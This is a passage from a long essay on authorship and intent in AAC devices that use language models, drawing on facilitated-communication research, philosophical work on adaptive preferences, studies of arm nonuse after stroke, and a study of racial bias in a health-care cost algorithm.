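Accepting a suggestion would be more informative if users also had a quick way to say "close, but not quite". SpeakFaster's word replacement partly provides this, since the first man took only about 5 to 7 seconds to choose a replacement word. It lets a user change "backyard" to "bedroom", but it doesn't help if the whole sentence sounds too cheerful.

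### Proposals for measuring intent

Frisch and colleagues argue that counting words per minute is not enough and propose several ways to check whether a sentence kept its author's meaning. Each has a weakness when corrections are slow:

| Proposed measure | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Compare the meaning of the output with the intended sentence, using a language model as judge | Somebody has to know the intended sentence |
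| Ask users how well the text matched their intent, and count their corrections | Users make fewer corrections when correcting is hard, which looks like accuracy |
| Check whether the message achieved its purpose | A request for coffee can succeed in entirely the wrong tone |
| Have users review their own logs and rate accuracy and control | Users may not remember what they first meant |

The last of these seems the most promising for everyday use, because it removes the time pressure under which the user accepted the sentence. A rating also takes only one selection, while a correction might take dozens. Frisch and colleagues acknowledge that measuring intent is still a major methodological problem. Laboratory studies often avoid the problem by telling participants what to communicate. Frisch and colleagues suggest including rare words or asking participants to write things they expect the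 system to handle poorly. Such sentences are a good test because the model is least likely to produce them from its prior.

### The warning from facilitated communication

AAC has had a serious dispute about authorship before, over facilitated communication. In this method, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while the person points to letters. Advocates believed it revealed the thoughts of people who had seemed unable to use language.

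In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested whether the disabled person or the facilitator was choosing the words in facilitated communication. According to *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* (Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi, 2014), a T-shaped screen let the researchers show the two people different pictures. The pair typed the correct name for the disabled person's picture only when the facilitator had seen the same one. When the pictures differed, any correct name they typed was for the facilitator's picture.

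When the disabled person and the facilitator see the same picture, the typed answer can't show who wrote it, because either of them could have supplied the name. Showing them different pictures can reveal who is choosing the words. Nerves or trouble finding words might explain why the disabled person failed to name a picture, but not why she typed the name of one that only the facilitator had seen.

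In another 1993 experiment, Szempruch and Jacobson used no screen. According to the abstract on the Behaviorist Book Club's website, they showed each of 23 people a picture of a familiar object and named it aloud while the facilitator was out of the room. The facilitator then came back and helped the person type what it was. Participants worked in their usual setting with facilitators they had chosen, in blocks of three trials on two days. None of the participants labelled the pictures accurately.

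Saloviita and his co-authors report that facilitators seem unaware of their role and are surprised by the evidence, so a helper's sincerity does not show who wrote a message.

Facilitated communication still has defenders. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* notes that the method originally aimed to withdraw physical support as people became more capable. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objects to professional statements that it believes presume none of these messages are the users' own words, and it fears the statements will take away non-speaking people's right to communicate. A 2023 analysis, *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, found traces of both the user's and the facilitator's style in facilitated writing, but it could not show who had supplied the content, which is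 what the picture tests examined. The International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication (ISAAC) does not accept the method as a valid form of AAC or as a way to communicate important decisions.

In independent augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), the user operates the device without anyone guiding her hand, and she can type the name of a picture that nobody else in the room has seen. The failure of facilitated communication is therefore no reason to doubt what she types.

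### An authorship test for a language model

Griffiths and colleagues worry that some uses of language models could repeat the mistake. They had ChatGPT reply to one side of a conversation about rain and a pub crawl, with no contribution from any AAC user. The replies were plausible but did not express any person's opinion. Griffiths and colleagues do not think every device with a language model would work this way, and they distinguish users who understand a message and consciously choose it from users who do not understand what the device is saying for them.

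An equivalent of the picture test would give the user and the model different information. The researcher might show the user a key, while the text supplied to the model describes a cup. The user would then use the device to tell a partner what she had seen. An answer of "key" would show that the content came from her, and "cup" would show that it came from the model's context.

The researcher would also need to record how much the user had typed. Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures and the model has no information about which one she saw. A device that speaks without input from her will be right one time in eight. If she can choose once from five suggestions, each naming a different picture, she can be right at most five times in eight. If the names all begin with different letters, she can identify any picture by typing one letter. A low score with five suggestions would therefore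 reflect the limits of the device, and the researcher should compare it with the same user's score when she spells out the answer.

The test should include some unlikely pictures. In the day-centre example, half the users should want to go, because if every user meant "I don't want to go", a device that always spoke the likelier sentence would get a perfect score.

If researchers save a language model and its context, they can run it again with the user's letters removed or replaced, a check that was impossible with a human facilitator. If the model produces the same sentence, her letters did not determine the content. She may still have wanted to say it, since people often choose ready-made phrases. Researchers then need to find out whether she understood the sentence and could easily have refused it.

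That is hard to ensure in slow conversation, but some writing allows more time. The first author of *Choosing a PEFT Variant for Per-Patient Dysarthric ASR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, has motor neurone disease and communicates only through an AI-assisted eye-gaze system. According to the paper's declaration, a language model helped with the research and drafting, and the authors made all the scientific decisions and reviewed everything the AI produced. The declaration compares the AI to a screen reader for blind people, but a screen reader does not add words of its own, so the authors' claim to this text depends on their review.

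A picture test can't detect the kind of influence P3 described, because the researcher decides what the user has to say. A researcher could instead ask the user's opinion before she sees any suggestions, using a scale that needs only one selection. For example, P3 could have rated pineapple on pizza from 1 to 5, and the researcher could have compared that rating with the joke she accepted. If they disagreed, a second rating afterwards would help show whether she had changed her mind or had just taken the quickest reply.

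## When limits shape wants, habits and records

A joke-writing tool may have changed P3's opinion of pineapple on pizza within one conversation, but a physical limit can act on a person's wants for decades. The woman who cannot climb her stairs may have missed her old bedroom badly at first but say ten years later that she is happier on the ground floor. If she means it, an assistant will find no hidden wish to go upstairs, however well it models what she can physically do. It still has to decide how much weight to give her contentment, since her inability to climb the stairs may have produced it.

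### The fox and the grapes

Philosophers use the term "adaptive preference" for a want that someone forms or lowers because she has few options. Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was arguing against utilitarians, who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

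For Elster, an adaptive preference is one that forms without the person's control or awareness. Someone who deliberately trains herself to enjoy what she can have does not have one, and neither does someone who changes her mind because she has learned something. As a test, Elster proposed that if a person wants to do something and is free both to do it and not to, necessity can't be shaping her want.

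Martha Nussbaum thinks this account is too broad in what it condemns. In *Women and Human Development*, she points out that children stop wanting to fly like birds, and that she herself gave up hoping to be the best opera singer in the world. Nobody thinks these adjustments need correcting. A serf's failure to hope for political equality is different because people have a right to political equality but no right to be a great singer. Telling the cases apart therefore requires an account of what everyone is entitled to. Nussbaum's account is a list of central capabilities, meaning real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as being healthy or safe from violence. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference for having something on the list but not a habitual preference for doing without it.

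Her examples show why she is willing to discount what people want. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they were demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. She also cites a survey that the economist Amartya Sen made well known. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, nearly half of the widowers in an area near Calcutta described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of the widows. A system that inferred need from these complaints would have given the widowers priority, although the widows tended to be worse fed and less healthy.

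Nussbaum's second check is whether people who have lived both ways would go back. Women who learn to read do not wish to become illiterate again. Some women return to wearing a veil, but Nussbaum argues they rarely want to take the choice away from others. Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan, regretted giving up the veil but still fiercely opposed a campaign to make it compulsory.

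This check depends on the list more than it appears to. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds after a programme designed to change them, and a programme can also teach people to want less. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) quotes Nussbaum as saying that she would not call it progress if educational videos had taught women to hide at home all day. She uses her account of what is good for people to judge whether a change in what they want is an improvement.

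### When a want calls for intervention

Serene Khader, who writes about women in poor countries, worries that outsiders will misdiagnose them. A review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) quotes her definition of an adaptive preference. The preference must be inconsistent with basic flourishing and have formed in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and there must be reason to believe that the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She does not require the preference to be irrational or unconscious, because people with few options often choose sensibly among them.

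She describes three common mistakes. Observers may take a choice for what someone wants overall when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. They may overlook a trade-off forced by circumstances, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused her husband. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation.

Even when outsiders correctly identify an adaptive preference, Khader wants them to work out with the person what would improve her life, starting from a deliberately vague idea of flourishing. If her choice was sensible given her options, they should change the options, not her preferences. The reviewer asks why anyone would then call the preference adaptive, since the problem is her conditions. Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who still do not want to flourish after this discussion.

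### Barnes's objection

Elizabeth Barnes argues that people are far too quick to explain away disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her book, she defends the view that physical disability does not by itself make a life better or worse, though it can do either depending on what it is combined with, and can still cause some harm. Much of her evidence is what disabled people report about their own lives, so her case would be much weaker if those reports were only sour grapes.

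In their review of *The Minority Body*, Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo set out Barnes's three replies. First, if having fewer options made satisfaction suspect, we would also have to doubt men who are content with their lives, since men cannot bear children. Second, calling a preference adaptive in Nussbaum's sense assumes that disability leaves people worse off, which is the point in dispute. Third, disbelieving people because they belong to a stigmatised group is itself an injustice. Campbell and Stramondo mostly agree with her, but they worry that the second reply may also bar Barnes from assuming that the preferences aren't adaptive, just as it bars critics from assuming that they are.

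Her opponents can also resist the comparison with men. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, notes that sceptics who think disability is bad and being male is not will apply the adaptation argument only to disability. But Marsh adds that everyone adapts to their circumstances, so sceptics who distrust disabled people's satisfaction for that reason should also distrust their own.

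Marsh also separates claims that require different evidence. A deaf woman is very well placed to know that she values her life. If she has never heard, she is less well placed to know that she would be no happier hearing, just as a hearing person can't be sure that deafness would make him miserable. Someone who has lived both ways is much better placed to compare them. Claims about disabled people in general need data, and the data are mixed. In one survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are almost completely paralysed, 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them after a cardiac arrest, although the survey's title refers to a "happy majority".

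The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) reports that most disabled people rate their quality of life as high, and much higher than non-disabled people expect. It also describes a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, who found that in most studies disabled people rate their quality of life somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate their own, and that the gap is much larger for certain disabilities. These averages support Barnes against the assumption that a disabled life must be miserable, but they can't show whether one woman's contentment with the ground floor reflects sound judgement or lowered hopes.

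### The woman on the ground floor

Suppose she slept upstairs until ten years ago, has since made a comfortable home on one floor, and tells her family that she doesn't want a lift. Each view looks for something different:

| View | What it asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | Did her taste for the ground floor form without her noticing, because she could not climb? | If she could freely go up and still stayed down, necessity would not be shaping her want |
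| Nussbaum | Does she lack an opportunity that everyone is entitled to? | If so, she should have the lift, and she need not use it |
| Khader | Is her life downstairs inconsistent with basic flourishing, did her want form in bad conditions, and might she change her mind? | Nobody should intervene if she lives well downstairs; if the only bath is upstairs, her family should discuss it with her |
| Barnes | Is there independent evidence that she is badly off? | Without it, her family should believe her |

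Elster's test may too readily rule out the stairs as the cause of her preference. If ten years downstairs have given her a lasting love of the garden door, she will stay downstairs even with a lift, although the stairs caused that taste. The test is a good way to tell whether she is still making do, but it does not reliably show where her preference came from.

Nussbaum's answer depends on how she words her list, because the woman can move around but can't reach every room of her own house. Nussbaum has already revised the list because of the same difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, earlier versions included using all five senses, which implied that blind and deaf people could not flourish. She later changed this to being able to use the senses.

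Khader's approach requires someone to guess whether the woman could be persuaded, and a relative who loves the idea of a lift will probably guess that she could. Barnes's approach protects her from that relative. Her testimony also suits Barnes's approach well, because she remembers living on both floors. But Barnes is defending disabled people's judgement that their lives are good, and someone can be glad of her life and still want a lift. A helper who took "I'm happy as I am" to mean "I want no help" would be misusing Barnes's argument.

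The family can therefore make two mistakes. They may treat her contentment as settled and preserve a restriction as though it were one of her values. For example, she refused a lift in the first year because it cost too much, and everyone remembers the refusal, but nobody mentions the lift again when the price falls. They may also treat her contentment as mere adaptation and overrule something she really values, for example by spending her savings on the lift and moving her bed upstairs. This second mistake is hard for her to correct, because they can explain away her protests as more adaptation. The UN committee's standard, the best interpretation of her will and preferences, does not settle whether the old wish or the new one should guide them.

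Begon's distinction removes some of the conflict. A preference can be a bad guide to what justice entitles a person to without being a bad guide to her own interests. Sen's widows may have had good reasons to put their children's food before their own, but they were still entitled to as much medical care as the widowers. Likewise, the woman may be right that she is better off downstairs, but her satisfaction would be no reason for a council to stop funding lifts. Her family can make sure that a lift is available on fair terms without deciding whether her contentment is authentic. They only have to let her decide whether to use it, and stop asking if their questions start to pressure her.

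### An arm that works but goes unused

A limit can also leave behind a habit that the person never chose and might not defend. After a stroke, many people have one weak arm and do everything with the other. At first they have to, but as the weak arm recovers, some still don't use it even though they could.

*The functional significance of cortical reorganization* traces the theory of "learned nonuse" to experiments on monkeys that had lost the feeling in a limb, and to a 1980 article that set it out. According to the theory, early attempts to use the limb fail, and the animal or person learns to rely on the other one and continues to do so after the weakness has passed. *Virtuous and Vicious Cycles of Arm Use and Function Post-stroke* defines non-use as the difference between what a patient can do when instructed and what she does when she has a choice. It adds that using the weak arm may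 take more effort, in which case avoiding it could be sensible.

Tests of non-use therefore compare which arm people use when instructed with which they use when free to choose. A reach on instruction shows ability, as the wheelchair drivers' practice turns did, while a free choice also reflects habit, effort and preference. In *Measuring Habitual Arm Use Post-stroke With a Bilateral Time-Constrained Reaching Task*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2018) projected targets onto a horizontal surface and recorded which arm 22 people with mild to moderate weakness chose to reach with. Participants were tested with no time limit, a medium one and a short one, because people choose more spontaneously when they have to hurry.

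Interpreting the gap between the two conditions requires a baseline. Suppose a right-handed woman who has had a stroke can reach 90% of the targets with her left arm when told to, but uses it for only 20% when free to choose. The gap is 70 percentage points. If she could reach every target before the stroke and chose her left arm for 40% of them, the gap was already 60 points. Most of the current gap would then reflect ordinary right-handedness, and treating all 70 points as a loss would mistake a preference for a limit.

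A reaching task scored with points can separate habit from effort more directly. Sporn, Bonyadi and colleagues (2025), in *Use of the non-paretic arm reflects a habitual behaviour in chronic stroke*, asked 30 long-term stroke survivors to choose whichever arm would score the most. They used a simplified form of a method that detects habits by making people respond before they have time to think. If someone picks the better-scoring weak arm when she has time, but the strong arm when she is rushed, habit is probably why. If she avoids the weak arm even with plenty of time, she may find it tiring or not trust it. Sporn and colleagues concluded that favouring the stronger arm reflects a habit.

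A woman may use her weak arm in the laboratory, where she can win points, but her strong arm in the kitchen, where there are none to win and a failed reach may break a cup. She may use the strong arm at home out of habit, or because she doesn't want to break anything.

### What constraint-induced therapy changed

Constraint-induced movement therapy tries to undo non-use by restraining the stronger arm while therapists train the weaker one. Wolf, Winstein and colleagues (2006) tested it in the EXCITE trial, with 222 people who had suffered a stroke three to nine months earlier. They randomly assigned 106 to the therapy and 116 to usual care, which ranged from no treatment to ordinary physiotherapy. For two weeks, the therapy group wore a mitt on the stronger hand for most of their waking hours and practised tasks with the weaker one for up to six hours a day on weekdays. The researchers compared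 the groups a year later:

| Measure | Therapy: before, then after a year | Usual care: before, then after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Time to complete arm tasks on request | 19.3 seconds, 9.3 seconds | 24.0 seconds, 17.7 seconds |
| Reported use of the weak arm in daily life (0 to 5) | 1.21, 2.13 | 1.15, 1.65 |
| Reported quality of its movement (0 to 5) | 1.26, 2.23 | 1.18, 1.66 |

All three differences between the groups were statistically significant. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the therapy increased use of the arm, but the effect was moderate. Reported use rose by 0.92 points with the therapy and by 0.50 without it, and a score of about 2 still means that people did most things with the stronger arm. Participants also rated their own use knowing which treatment they had received.

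The trial can't show whether the therapy group had wanted to use their weak arms all along, because ability and use improved together. Someone who had avoided a slow arm for good reasons, not out of habit, would also use it more once it became faster.

Other evidence suggests that neither ability nor restraint is the whole explanation. According to *Principles of Neurorehabilitation After Stroke*, standard therapy improves what the weak arm can do without increasing its use in daily life. The systematic review *Rehabilitation of Motor Function after Stroke* found three trials, with 96 people in total, in which restraint without special training had results similar to those of standard rehabilitation or of training both arms. If a bad habit were the only obstacle, restraint alone might have done better, but 96 people are too few to rule out a useful effect.

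Choices can also cause inability. *Stroke Rehabilitation Reaches a Threshold* reports that some people with milder strokes keep improving for months after training ends, possibly because every attempt to use the arm is further practice. An early decision to spare the arm can therefore make it weaker, which gives the person more reason to keep sparing it. A physiotherapist who measured the arm at that point would find a real inability that resulted partly from a choice.

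Two weeks of encouragement may have changed what people wanted, too. A woman who had stopped caring about her left hand might start to care when she sees it pick up a spoon. Researchers would have to ask her before treatment which activities she wanted the hand for, then see whether those were the ones that changed. The people in EXCITE had at least volunteered for a demanding treatment, which is evidence that they wanted a better arm. We can infer little from this about what patients who declined wanted.

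### Spending recorded as need

Limits can also distort records without changing anybody's wants or habits. Many American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high prediction as a sign of great need.

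Spending depends on access as well as on illness. Suppose two women each need $10,000 of care a year, but only one gets all of it, because the other can't take time off work and gets $6,000 worth. A perfect forecast of spending will rank the second woman as healthier. Her record resembles that of driver B, whose completed left turns equaled her attempts times her success rate.

Obermeyer and his co-authors found this pattern on a large scale. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its cost forecasts would not have revealed the problem. But among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above that threshold, and the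 researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% if patients with equal scores had been equally ill.

The researchers in this study judged patients' need for care by diagnoses and test results, but nobody recorded what care the patients wanted. Some of the missing spending may have come from patients refusing care, since the researchers mention distrust of doctors as well as obstacles such as transport and childcare. Their correction did not have to separate refusal from inability, because a person with five chronic illnesses is ill whether she can't reach a clinic or won't go. An assistant deciding whether to book her an appointment would need to know which it was.

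The researchers told the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they replaced predicted cost with a measure that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule on discrimination by tools that support patient care decisions. From May 2025, it required hospitals and other organisations receiving federal health funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The software in the study used age and sex, though not race, so a hospital following the rule should have looked at it. However, the rule does not forbid using past spending as a stand-in for need.
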